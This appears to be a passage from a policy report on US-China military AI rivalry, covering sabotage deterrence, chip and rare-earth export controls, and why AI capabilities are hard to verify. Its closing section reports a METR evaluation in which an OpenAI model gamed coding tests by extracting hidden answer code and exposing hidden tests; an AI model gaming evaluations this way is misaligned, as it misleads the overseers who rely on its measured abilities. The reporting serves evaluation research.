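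Hendrycks and Khoja answer that threats could still be useful against a determined rival. If the threats concerned only the riskiest methods, the rival might choose safer ones. If it defended its data centres instead, it would have less money for research, and refusing to negotiate would reveal its intentions. They want MAIM to give states some years to agree on something easier to verify, and delaying the project may be enough for that. This claim is more modest and more plausible than the claim that threats would deter the project altogether.

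Delaney suggests that China could plant hidden flaws in American models or merely claim to have done so. Even a false claim might make the United States hesitate to trust its models with military work. This is close to deterrence by doubt, since a bluff could replace some of the sabotage. But a false claim might also provoke retaliation for an attack that never took place.

### Whether China would act and the United States would yield

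Delaney divides the case for MAIM into three claims, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. Each estimate after the first assumes the earlier claims are true.

| Claim | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States develops superintelligence | about 70% |
| China then sabotages American AI enough to delay it by at least six months | about 60% |
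| The United States backs down instead of risking a world war | about 60% |

Multiplying these probabilities gives a chance of about 25% that MAIM slows AI development by six months or more. The probabilities are personal judgements, but they show that MAIM depends on several conditions all being met. Even if China were certain to recognise the danger, the chance would rise only to 36%.

China might not recognise in time that the United States was approaching superintelligence. Delaney notes that many influential people in China doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence, so Beijing could watch American progress closely and still misjudge what it meant. Beijing might also expect to copy or steal American models quickly enough to avoid falling far behind. A reply defending MAIM, posted under Wildeford and Delaney's article, accepts that a small and stable gap would give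 states less reason to sabotage. It adds that theft is arguably sabotage too, because it narrows the gap.

The fear behind MAIM also depends on superintelligence being able to disarm a nuclear power. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, counters this with Edward Geist's argument that AI may improve military deception. If AI helped a state hide its missiles as much as it helped an enemy find them, nuclear deterrence could survive. Delaney likewise thinks that an early superintelligence would struggle to disable every weapon, and that dozens of warheads might remain. If the danger of being disarmed is smaller, China has less reason to risk a war by attacking American data centres.

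Current attitudes also count against the threat. Wildeford and Delaney observe that governments regard training an AI as legitimate business and a missile strike on a data centre as an outrage. Hendrycks and Khoja think these attitudes could change, since mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. War might change them sooner. Delaney expects that attacks on American AI would seem less outlandish if fighting over Taiwan had already begun, and Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a Taiwan crisis more likely to end in war.

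### Deterring the saboteur

A government that plans to sabotage a rival's AI project must consider how the rival would respond. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 US nuclear posture review, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A Chinese cyberattack on an American AI project might bring such a response, so Beijing could prefer to risk American dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja cite much the same American threat as evidence that ambiguity deters. If ambiguity does deter, it also protects the American projects that China would need to attack.

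Suppose China would gain 30 units from delaying the American project and lose 300 in a war over the sabotage. A chance of war above 10% would then deter the attack. If Chinese leaders thought the project threatened their survival, the delay might be worth 240, and the chance would have to exceed 80%. Vague American threats might therefore fail to protect the projects China feared most, even though they would protect those that worried it only moderately.

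Wildeford and Delaney describe an American strategy built on this logic. The United States would promise massive retaliation for sabotage, protect its data centres, and make it hard for rivals to judge how far its AI had advanced. They call the strategy risky, though not obviously riskier than MAIM would be without firm agreement on red lines. Its ambiguity about capabilities would support the race rather than slow it, and would hide information that a rival needs to stay calm.

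*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda published in July, recommends a milder version, in which the US government would adopt a detailed and largely classified policy on how it would respond to the theft or sabotage of American AI, and a public position that is "deliberately less specific". The responses could include sanctions and diplomatic penalties. This is one of the clearest recent proposals for strategic ambiguity in AI, but it aims to protect American systems rather than restrain either side's AI development.

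Jacob Stokes, whose 2024 testimony described the PLA's secrecy about military AI, has also written a paper on what Washington might do if China were about to reach AGI first. He suggests that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation, and lists missiles and bombs as the final and most dangerous option. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* presents the paper as a call for bombing, but the passages it quotes are more cautious. TechRadar also reports that Iranian missiles hit Amazon data centres and disrupted American military systems. This supports the claim that data centres are vulnerable, but is little evidence of whether one nuclear power would dare to strike another's.

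Lonergan doubts that threats can prevent a state from developing advanced AI. A government cannot easily describe in advance which systems it would punish a rival for building, or tell when the rival is close to building one, and the rival may expect the advantage to outweigh any penalty. She thinks states are more likely to deter particular uses of military AI in particular situations, although the opacity of AI would make violations hard to define there too. Cyber policy offers some support for this view, since great powers have struggled to deter hostile cyber activity in general but have done better against specific attacks.

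To prevent development itself, MIRI would set the line earlier, at the production of advanced chips or the concentration of compute in data centres. Lonergan also sees some promise in threatening the energy, facilities and chips on which AI depends. Governments can observe these things more easily than the abilities of an unfinished model, and could act before a dangerous system was nearly complete. But an earlier line would restrict much civilian AI, and MIRI accepts that this would delay some of AI's benefits.

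## Chip controls and rare earths as mutual leverage

The United States and China already pressure each other's technology industries by restricting supplies, which is much less dangerous than sabotage. Washington's compute controls limit the advanced chips that Chinese firms can buy or rent. Beijing's export licences limit supplies of rare earths (17 metals used in magnets, motors and missile guidance) and other minerals that chipmakers need. Either government could seriously harm the other's industry by cutting off supplies, but a trade truce has mostly kept them from doing so since autumn 2025. This standoff is therefore the best available test of whether mutual deterrence can restrain anything connected with AI.

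### How the controls would slow Chinese military AI

Governments cannot easily stop algorithms or data from crossing borders, but only a few companies make the best AI chips, and those companies depend on a few equipment suppliers. If China cannot buy or make these chips, its developers must train models on slower or fewer chips, and the PLA will probably get weaker models and get them later.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment in October 2022. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023), BIS aimed to counter purchases that could further China's military modernisation. A year later, it extended the limits to less capable chips and to more countries through which chips might reach China.

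The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 went much further. Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) explains that it would have required licences for chip exports to most of the world, let 18 allies buy chips without limit and given most other countries a national allowance. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. It kept the older controls on China. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) notes that the administration announced no replacement for the rule.

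In January 2026 BIS loosened its chip controls on China. It had normally refused licences for Nvidia's H200, a chip about 18 months behind the company's best, but now it would judge each application separately. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), sales to China could not exceed half of those to American customers, an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and Washington took a 25% tariff as they passed through the country.

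Few H200s reached China at first. By May the Commerce Department had cleared ten Chinese companies to buy them, but the buyers pulled back after guidance from Beijing, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* (2026). In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that exports had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) describes the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August. By then China was also licensing imports case by case, and it required most of the chips to stay outside the mainland.

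Sales then grew, and in the quarter to 25 October Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation. Several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, and Financial Express reports that about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong, awaiting permission to enter the mainland. On 17 November Nvidia announced that it had stopped these shipments, without giving a reason. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned five days earlier over a scandal involving a businesswoman whom US officials suspect of spying for China, which Beijing denies. The board reinstated him on 23 November after "senior levels" of the US government intervened, according to The New Indian Express' *Jensen Huang returns as Nvidia CEO after US government input* (2026). By early December there was no public sign that shipments had resumed.

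Meanwhile, BIS had moved against a larger source of supply, the foreign data centres where Chinese firms rented the best chips because they could not buy them. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced compute from such rentals and another 7% from smuggled chips, according to NDTV Profit's *US Chip Curbs Force Xi To Weigh Response Before Trump Summit*.

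A rule issued on 16 November requires a licence for chips going to any data centre that gives Chinese-owned firms more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 H100 or H200 chips. The rule also requires licences for exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that the rule formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule.

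Limiting a country's compute is an indirect way to limit its army's. Suppose China has 100 units of compute and the PLA needs 2. If controls cut the total to 50, Beijing can still give the PLA its 2 units and leave civilian firms to bear the loss. The controls would then slow military AI mainly by weakening the commercial models the PLA uses, such as DeepSeek. They would affect the PLA more directly if it needed very large training runs of its own.

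### Beijing's answer, step by step

Chinese exporters need the Commerce Ministry's approval to ship controlled minerals, which the ministry can grant, refuse or delay. The controls began with gallium and germanium in August 2023. In December 2024 the ministry banned exports of both, along with antimony, to the United States. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that the ban was widely seen as retaliation for tighter American chip controls. In April 2025, after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, the ministry required licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them.

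The sharpest exchange came that autumn. On 29 September, Washington's Affiliates Rule extended export restrictions to any company at least half owned by firms on its blacklists, according to Swanson's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (2025). On 9 October, Beijing announced that even foreign companies would need its permission to export goods containing more than 0.1% Chinese rare-earth material. Antena 3's *China suspendă mai multe restricții în exportul de pământuri rare* (2025) adds that the rules barred licences for military users. Trump then threatened a 100% tariff and a ban on critical software exports, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* (2025).

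Trump and Xi settled the dispute in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. Washington suspended the Affiliates Rule and dropped the 100% tariff. Beijing suspended its October rules for a year and, in a separate notice, lifted the ban on gallium and related minerals until 27 November 2026. Hindustan Times' *China to suspend some rare earth curbs, US chip firm probes* (2025) reports that the White House also expected China to issue general licences, which would in effect remove the April controls. Antena 3, however, reports that those controls stayed in force.

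Neither side stopped all hostile measures. *US-China rare earth clash 2.0?* (Seth, 2026) reports that in June 2026 China put ten American firms on its export control list and restricted government purchases from 46. On 9 November, Beijing extended its suspension of new rare earth controls by only two months, to 10 January 2027 (The Straits Times, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026).

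The American rule on rented chips came a week later. On 17 November China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures "if the US persists", according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. On 24 November Beijing still extended the gallium suspension to 27 January. The next day Washington proposed a 20% tariff on Chinese goods, and Beijing said it reserved the right to take "necessary measures", according to The Standard's *China warns of 'necessary measures' after new US tariffs* (2026).

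### Fear of retaliation and other reasons for restraint

If the truce rests on mutual deterrence, fear of retaliation should explain these concessions, but several had other causes.

| Restraint or concession | Most likely main reason |
|---|---|
| Washington suspends the Affiliates Rule, November 2025 | Fear of losing rare earths |
| Beijing suspends its October rules, November 2025 | Fear of tariffs, and Washington's concession in return |
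| Washington allows some H200 sales, January 2026 | Commercial interest |
| Beijing keeps most H200s out, 2026 | Support for Chinese chipmakers |
| Nvidia stops H200 shipments, November 2026 | Probably political pressure at home |
| Beijing leaves the rule on rented chips unanswered, November 2026 | Domestic politics and a wish to see how Washington enforces it |

The best evidence of fear comes from the autumn of 2025. The Wire China's *The Chokepoint Race* (2025) concludes that Beijing's new restrictions forced Washington to delay a major expansion of its controls. But Beijing got the Affiliates Rule suspended after failing to deter it, which political scientists call compellence. Both governments also gave up measures that were only weeks old, before many companies had adjusted to them.

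Deterrence seems to have worked better during the following year. NDTV Profit describes a tacit bargain in which Washington held off on new technology restrictions and China kept exporting minerals. The H200 decision went further than that bargain required, and commercial interest explains it better. Huang had lobbied for it for months, and the government would earn money from each sale. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three unnamed people, that Kessler pressed his staff to approve sales faster. But Trump presented the decision as an agreement with Xi, so diplomacy may have played some part.

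The bargain broke down in November 2026 largely because of American politics. Republicans had lost the midterm elections, and The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) describes a Commerce Department rushing to show that it was cracking down, after reports that it had ignored smuggling. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the new rule. Even so, Trump put off tougher limits. "I don't think you want to insult China just before you get there," he told reporters, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. He may have feared retaliation, or he may only have wanted to avoid giving offense before a summit.

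Beijing's restraint that month is just as hard to interpret. In The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026), Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's Commerce Ministry, says Beijing is being patient while Washington decides what it wants. Xi also wants stable relations before a Communist Party congress in 2027. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University says Beijing keeps a "re-escalation switch" in case the next chip measure goes further. Beijing's threat applied only if Washington persisted, and Beijing can decide for itself when that has happened, so its restraint does not clearly show that it was bluffing.

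Mutual deterrence therefore describes the largest measures fairly well but the smaller ones badly. An analyst quoted by CNA expects China to treat the MATCH Act, a bill to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment, as a red line. A rule about rented chips apparently did not cross that line. The truce also lacks the reassurance that deterrence depends on. *The US-China trade war seems to have subsided* (2026), a Guardian column, argues that the two governments have not built mutual assurances and that each is preparing to win the next round.

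### Licences as a form of ambiguity

Discretionary licensing leaves a rival unsure when its supplies will stop and why. A government can slow approvals without announcing a penalty, favour companies that lobby on its behalf, and ease restrictions without publicly backing down. When Beijing lifted its gallium ban in 2025, it still required licences, which Tom's Hardware's *China suspends ban on rare earth exports to the U.S* (2025) says preserved its "discretionary leverage". Renewing a suspension for two months works similarly, because Beijing can retaliate by letting the suspension expire, without drafting new rules.

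But a buyer may not be able to tell whether a licensing delay is deliberate pressure or routine paperwork. American officials have complained all year that magnets arrive too slowly. A German investors' article, *US-China-Handelsfrieden* (2026), cites trade figures showing that China exported a record 41,892 tonnes of magnets from January to August 2026, of which only 9.6% went to the United States, the lowest share in the series. Slow licensing could explain that share, but so could American buyers switching to other suppliers. If Washington cannot tell whether a delay is deliberate, it may retaliate when Beijing intended no threat, or ignore a threat that Beijing did intend.

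American rules have been vague too. In October 2023 BIS barred exports of advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not say whether this covered renting. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), companies concluded that renting was allowed, and demand for chips rose in Malaysia, Singapore and their neighbours. BIS now says such rentals have been illegal since 2023, although WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS advice that providing computing power fell outside the export rules. The companies went ahead because the expected penalty was light, as a state would if it faced a vague red line for sabotage.

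Some buyers went around the rules. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes research that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese models suggesting that developers had trained them on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which Washington bans from export to China. The evidence is indirect but supports earlier claims by US officials. A Senate letter cited reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, had bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips since June 2024, according to Observer's *Jensen Huang Resigns. Colette Kress Takes Over Nvidia Days Before Earnings* (2026). US authorities suspect, but have not proved, that some of those chips went to China.

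Unpredictable supply also gives buyers a reason to stockpile. Suppose a manufacturer can spend $2 million on a reserve of magnets that would save it $10 million if Beijing stopped issuing export licences. If the manufacturer sees a 5% chance of a stoppage, the reserve saves $0.5 million on average, which is less than its price. At 30%, it saves $3 million and is worth buying. The uncertainty that gives Beijing leverage in a negotiation therefore also leads buyers to build reserves, which weaken that leverage later.

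### Why leverage shrinks

Cutting off supplies hurts a rival only until it finds a substitute. Suppose American industry would lose 10 units a year without Chinese minerals, and Washington values a new chip rule at 15 units. If finding replacements would take four years, the total loss would be 40, and a 37.5% chance of a cut-off would be enough to deter the rule. If it would take two years, the loss would be 20, and the chance would have to be 75%. If it would take one year, the loss would be only 10, and even a certain cut-off would not deter the rule.

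Beijing's leverage over mineral supplies will probably last for some years, though it will differ from one mineral to another. China produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, according to The Straits Times, and Tom's Hardware judged in 2025 that Western efforts to diversify were years from meaningful output. Trump said in November 2026 that the United States would have all the rare earths it needs in ten months, which seems optimistic.

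American leverage over chips is shrinking too. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, studies the release of AI models rather than chip exports, but part of the mathematics carries over. If a state can obtain a substitute by several independent routes, each with a constant chance of success, the average wait is one divided by the sum of the yearly rates:

average wait = 1/(λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃)

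Suppose China could obtain enough advanced chips by renting at a rate of 0.5 a year, by smuggling at 0.3 and by making its own at 0.2.

| Routes open to China | Average wait |
|---|---|
| Renting, smuggling and its own production | 1 year |
| Smuggling and its own production | 2 years |
| Its own production only | 5 years |
| Its own production only, at twice the rate | 2.5 years |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why closing one route may achieve little while others stay open. A control can also undo part of its own effect. In this example, if losing foreign chips leads Beijing to double its domestic efforts, half of the five-year delay disappears. Commey's main point is that withholding delays only those who lack other routes. The PLA, which gets priority for scarce chips, may have more such routes than a Chinese start-up.

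China's own production is growing. The research firm TrendForce expects Chinese suppliers, led by Huawei and Cambricon, to take nearly 80% of the country's AI server market in 2026, while the foreign share falls from 34% to 21%. In The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026), Kyle Chan of Brookings links China's confidence in its own chips to the near absence of chip controls from the September summit. Chinese chips still lag in quality, however, and their market share is high partly because Beijing keeps many Nvidia chips out. When Washington announced the rule on rented chips, Tencent's president said it "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express.

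Washington therefore faces a choice about how to use its lead in chips. Selling H200s gives China compute now but keeps its developers dependent on American technology, so a later threat to cut off sales would be more powerful. Withholding them slows China now but speeds up its search for a replacement. Beijing restricted H200s even after Washington approved the sales, which suggests that it saw the danger in depending on them. It also reportedly feared that the chips contained hidden vulnerabilities, since they had to pass through the United States.

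A government may also act early if it expects its leverage to shrink. If Beijing expects its hold over rare earths to be much weaker in three years, cutting off exports would be more effective now than later.

### A protected lead or a deeper race

Supporters of the controls argue that they preserve an American military advantage. Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to China as Trump Meets Xi* reports that John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, welcomed the November rule because it closed loopholes that China had exploited for years. Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026) reports that Democrats in Congress said H200 sales would help the Chinese military. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's finding that export restrictions explain most of the compute gap supports the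 argument about hardware, but it does not show that the gap has made Chinese weapons worse, particularly when Chinese military researchers can use American models.

Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has argued that restrictions strengthen China's chipmakers and that staying out of the Chinese market was a mistake. Business Today's *Nvidia's China dilemma* quotes him calling that mistake "hard to unwind". Nvidia stood to gain from sales to China, but the growth of Chinese suppliers supports part of his argument.

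*A Costly Illusion of Control*, a mid-2025 essay in the Cairo Review, argues more broadly that the controls have cost the chip industry hundreds of billions of dollars, provoked Chinese retaliation and obstructed an international agreement on AI safety. It also argues that the companies building China's most advanced models are civilian, with little or no connection to the military. That claim looks weaker after the PLA sought DeepSeek for a cyber range in 2026, although the PLA could use a company's model without controlling the company.

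The essay's most serious warning concerns Taiwan, where TSMC makes the most advanced AI chips. If Beijing believed that American companies using those chips were close to AI that could give the United States a decisive advantage, it might act against the island when it otherwise would not. Chip controls could also remove a reason for peace, because a war would probably stop Taiwan's chip production, and China would lose less from that if it already could not get the chips.

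In the earlier calculation for Taiwan, with a gain of 40 and a loss of 60, the chance of American intervention had to exceed 0.4 to deter Beijing. Suppose both figures included a loss of 10 from losing chip supplies. If the controls had already imposed that loss, the gain would be 50 and the loss 50, and the threshold would rise to 0.5. If Beijing also expected to lose 20 by waiting while the United States pulled ahead, the threshold would rise to 0.7.

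These effects depend on how completely the controls work. As long as Chinese firms can still buy, rent or smuggle chips made in Taiwan, they have something to lose from a war there. Licensed H200 sales add to their dependence on Taiwan, since TSMC makes those chips too. But China would lose much more than chips in a war, so the chip plants alone are unlikely to determine whether it goes to war.

### What the truce left alone

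The trade truce covers tariffs, minerals, farm purchases, port fees and investigations of chip companies. It sets no limits on military AI, including drones, targeting software and the use of AI in command, and both countries kept developing all three while it was in force.

Both governments also kept the restrictions that most directly affect each other's armed forces. Washington still bans exports of Nvidia's Blackwell and Rubin chips to China, citing military uses. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund points out in VOA that China still prohibits mineral exports to American military users. These bans may raise costs for both militaries, but they do little to deter, because a rival has less reason to fear a penalty it already faces. Either government could offer to lift its ban in exchange for limits on military AI, but neither is known to have done so.

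From 1 January 2027, according to *US-China-Handelsfrieden*, American defence contractors may also no longer buy magnets made in China or from materials mined or refined there, and routine exemptions will end. The change will probably make drones and missiles more expensive at first. If the contractors find enough magnets elsewhere, Beijing will lose much of its remaining power to limit how many of these weapons the United States can build.

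## Why military AI is hard to see and measure

Much of a military AI system's value lies in software that its owner can change overnight. Customs officers cannot count this software as they can crates of chips and magnets. Some of the resulting doubt is strategic ambiguity, which a government chooses to create. The rest is unavoidable uncertainty, which would remain even if both governments wanted to be open.

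A government can use deliberate ambiguity to bargain or to deter. If Beijing hides how many attack drones it has, it can offer to reveal the number in return for a concession, or keep it secret to make an attacker hesitate. But some uncertainty is unavoidable, and a government cannot offer to remove it. If Beijing wanted to prove that its Atlas drones never choose targets without human approval, it could show American officers the code, but they could not know whether the PLA would load the same code in a war.

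An invented example shows how much this weakens reassurance. Washington thinks there is a 40% chance that a Chinese site is breaking an agreement. Inspectors who never raise false alarms visit and find nothing wrong. If they were looking for a hidden missile and would miss one only 5% of the time, Washington's estimate should fall to about 3%. If they were looking for military work at a data centre and would miss it 80% of the time, the estimate should fall only to about 35%. An honest Chinese government would have been equally open in both cases, but at the data centre it would have exposed commercial secrets and gained very little trust.

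### The same model in an office and a headquarters

The political scientists Vaynman and Volpe define "distinguishability" as how easily other states can tell a technology's civilian uses from its military ones. They also consider how deeply the civilian and military sectors have adopted the technology, because inspecting something an army uses everywhere may expose its weaknesses. A technology is hardest to monitor when its civilian and military uses look alike and both sectors depend on it.

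In *The GPT Dilemma*, Hickey (2024) applies this idea to foundation models, large models that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Hickey, who works at OpenAI, divides a model's development into four stages and rates how well an outsider could tell civilian from military purposes at each stage.

| Stage | What an outsider would examine | How easy it is to tell the purpose |
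|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Algorithms | Very hard |
| Inputs | Training data | Hard |
| Inputs | Compute | Hard to moderate |
| Capabilities | Breadth, specialist knowledge, predictability | Harder as models become broader, more expert or less predictable |
| Use cases | Software and surrounding information | Moderate |
| Use cases | Hardware | Fairly easy |
| Deployment | Differences between civilian and military versions | Easier as the versions diverge |
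| Deployment | Civilian advances that also help the military | Harder as more advances carry over |

The inputs reveal the least, because the same chips can be used for climate modelling or war planning. Developers first train a model on a vast amount of general data, then fine-tune it on a smaller, more specific set. A model that has learned to recognise objects in ordinary pictures could be fine-tuned on satellite images to detect an enemy's missiles moving. The fine-tuning data would reveal the model's purpose, but fine-tuning takes few resources and outsiders are unlikely to see it.

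A finished model is a set of learned numbers, called weights, stored in relatively small files that someone could copy or move without being easily detected. Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) point out in *Mind the Gap* that an attacker can also train a replica without the files, using a model's answers and only the access that customers have. Deleting a model, unlike destroying a missile, does not prove that it is gone, because copies may survive.

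At the capabilities stage, military AI is hard to assess mainly because one model can serve many purposes. A language model that answers customers' questions can help intelligence analysts, and one that assists with medical diagnosis might triage wounded soldiers. Older military systems had narrower uses, which sometimes reassured rivals. In 2009 Vladimir Putin supported an American plan to deploy the Aegis missile defence system because it would do little against Russian missiles, and Washington could credibly say its concern was Iran. By contrast, an AI model that predicts the paths of medium-range missiles might learn to predict those of longer-range ones. Hickey accepts that Aegis would still need different hardware to attack distant targets, which is why he rates hardware as the easiest thing to interpret.

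For the deployment stage, "Strategic Ambiguity and Two-Sided Deterrence in US-China Military AI Competition" compares civilian progress with the military progress that follows from it. If civilian models improve by 10% and military performance improves by 9% as a result, the ratio is 0.9, and a rival has reason to fear almost any commercial advance. If the ratio is 0.1, the rival could ignore most of them. The ratio is lower for drones because they need small, fast models that run on board, while office assistants use large ones. Military planning and weapons research could use much the same models as civilian work, so the ratio could be higher there.

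Hickey judged in 2024 that the ratio was low, partly because the models were too unreliable for many military jobs. The PLA's search for DeepSeek and Chinese researchers' use of American models suggest that the ratio has since risen, though nobody appears to have measured it. He was also somewhat reassured that every leading developer was then American and could enforce rules against misuse. Capable Chinese open-weight models have weakened that safeguard, because users can remove the restrictions.

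### Why a missile treaty was easier

Hickey compares foundation models with the weapons covered by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Washington and Moscow agreed that these missiles were destabilising, and each was confident it could recognise the other's. Inspectors could count the missiles, check their serial numbers and watch them being destroyed without learning many other secrets.

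Washington and Beijing have not agreed on which AI models are dangerous. Inspectors visiting a data centre would struggle to confirm which model a weapon was using, since its owner could replace the software after they left. Test results would help if they showed that a model lacked an alarming capability, but an owner would probably keep secret any results showing that its model could track mobile nuclear launchers. A rival would therefore not know whether a missing result meant that the model was dangerous or that its owner was being ordinarily cautious.

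Hickey therefore thinks governments could limit weapons platforms more easily than the models inside them. But limits on platforms would not cover planning software and cyber tools, which need no special vehicle. Being able to tell the weapons apart made the treaty possible, but it still ended in 2019.

### Companies that may or may not serve the state

Private ownership adds to the uncertainty because a government that wants to reassure its rival about a private laboratory must first find out what the laboratory has built. Hickey notes that the chipmaker Fairchild once received up to 95% of its revenue from the American military or NASA, whereas today's AI developers earn most of theirs from civilian customers.

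The rival must also judge whether the company would help its government in a conflict. In an Oxford master's thesis, *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, Kot (2025) argues that this judgement depends on a country's economy and politics as well as on the technology. Taiwan dominates advanced chipmaking, for example, but worries Washington much less than China's technological rise does. Kot traces how far companies in China have had to serve the state since 1949 and how closely civilian industry has been tied to the military. He compares both with American export controls, which he treats as a measure of how threatened Washington felt.

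| Period in China | Companies and the state | Civilian and military industry | American controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mao | No real separation | A heavily militarised economy | Near-total embargo until 1971 |
| Deng to Hu | More separation | Arms makers enter civilian markets, then the army seeks civilian technology | Looser |
| Xi | Less separation | Closer ties under "military-civil fusion" | Tighter |

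A 2017 law passed under Xi requires organisations and citizens to assist intelligence work, and companies listed in China have had to set up Communist Party cells since 2018. The state also holds "golden shares", small stakes that give it unusual influence. A 1% stake in ByteDance's main Chinese company let the internet regulator appoint a director who reportedly could veto content. Private technology companies also sell directly to the PLA. Kot cites researchers at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who identified 273 suppliers in the PLA's published AI contracts for 2020 and found that about 61% were private technology companies.

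American officials at first restricted Chinese companies individually. Between May 2019 and March 2025, the number of Chinese names on the Commerce Department's Entity List for supporting the military rose from 132 to 712. The October 2022 chip controls applied to every buyer in China. Kot concludes that American officials had largely given up trying to separate civilian buyers from military ones.

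Some of the blurring between defence and commercial companies benefited China. China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned defence company, behaved much like a commercial firm and attracted foreign partners. In 2005 one of its institutes formed a joint venture with Harris, an American defence contractor. The venture reportedly made military-grade communications equipment for Chinese and Russian users. The blurring can also hurt ordinary Chinese companies, which may do no military work and still be unable to prove that they would refuse a future government order. The smartphone maker Xiaomi had to sue to get off the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies.

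The thesis shows that export controls tightened as the line between civilian and military blurred, but its evidence that one caused the other is weaker. Kot acknowledges that hostility could explain both, since a government that fears China will restrict more exports and see more Chinese companies as military. The dates partly support this objection. President Hu Jintao called for military-civil fusion in 2007, the same year an American rule reaffirmed the policy of approving exports for civilian use. In the 1980s Washington had even sold China military equipment, because both governments opposed the Soviet Union and the blurred line did not matter.

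Kot studies only Washington's view of China. He notes that Chinese strategists have closely studied, and sometimes copied, the ties between American industry and the Pentagon, so Beijing may find American companies just as hard to assess. Official statements about fusion may also exaggerate how much happens in practice. According to official Chinese sources, under 3.5% of relevant civilian companies were engaged in military development and production in 2016.

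Beijing could reduce this kind of doubt through political choices, though it could not make software hard to copy by decree. It could sell its golden shares, remove party cells from private companies and publish more of the army's contracts. Those steps would weaken its influence at home and might not persuade Washington.

### Progress without a mushroom cloud

When the Soviet Union secretly tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, British and American aircraft collected radioactive particles on paper filters. Some senior American officials still refused to believe the test had happened until they saw further intelligence, according to an essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point. The essay predicts that there will be no equivalent of those filters for superintelligence. It cites the surprise over DeepSeek's inexpensive models as evidence that governments can misjudge a rival's progress,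 and suggests that even the country that builds superintelligence may take time to recognise it.

An AI model is harder to test than a bomb, which either explodes or doesn't, because the model's ability depends partly on how people use it. Testers give it tasks, vary their instructions and watch for unexpected behaviour, so a poor result may mean only that they gave it poor instructions. The model may also improve with new tools or further training. A military would also need to know how the model performs with that military's own sensors.

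A June 2026 test shows how uncertain the results can be even with the developer's help. METR (2026), a non-profit group that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. OpenAI provided the final model and a version without its usual safeguards, along with access to the model's raw reasoning. METR wanted to estimate the model's 50% time horizon. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. It does not mean the model can run unattended for that long.

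GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others it slipped code into its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. The estimate depended on how METR scored these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
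| Counted as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The estimates for GPT-5.6 range from 11.3 hours to 270 hours, a factor of about 24. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the low figure would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, while the high figure is nearly seven working weeks. METR does not consider any of the figures a robust measurement.

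When an AI model cheats on a test, the right way to score it for military purposes depends on who is using the result. A commander who needs software to obey instructions should treat a forbidden shortcut as a failure. A rival worried about cyberattacks might treat the same shortcut as a success, because hacking consists of finding and exploiting flaws in computer systems. The two could watch the same test and reasonably disagree about how capable the model was.

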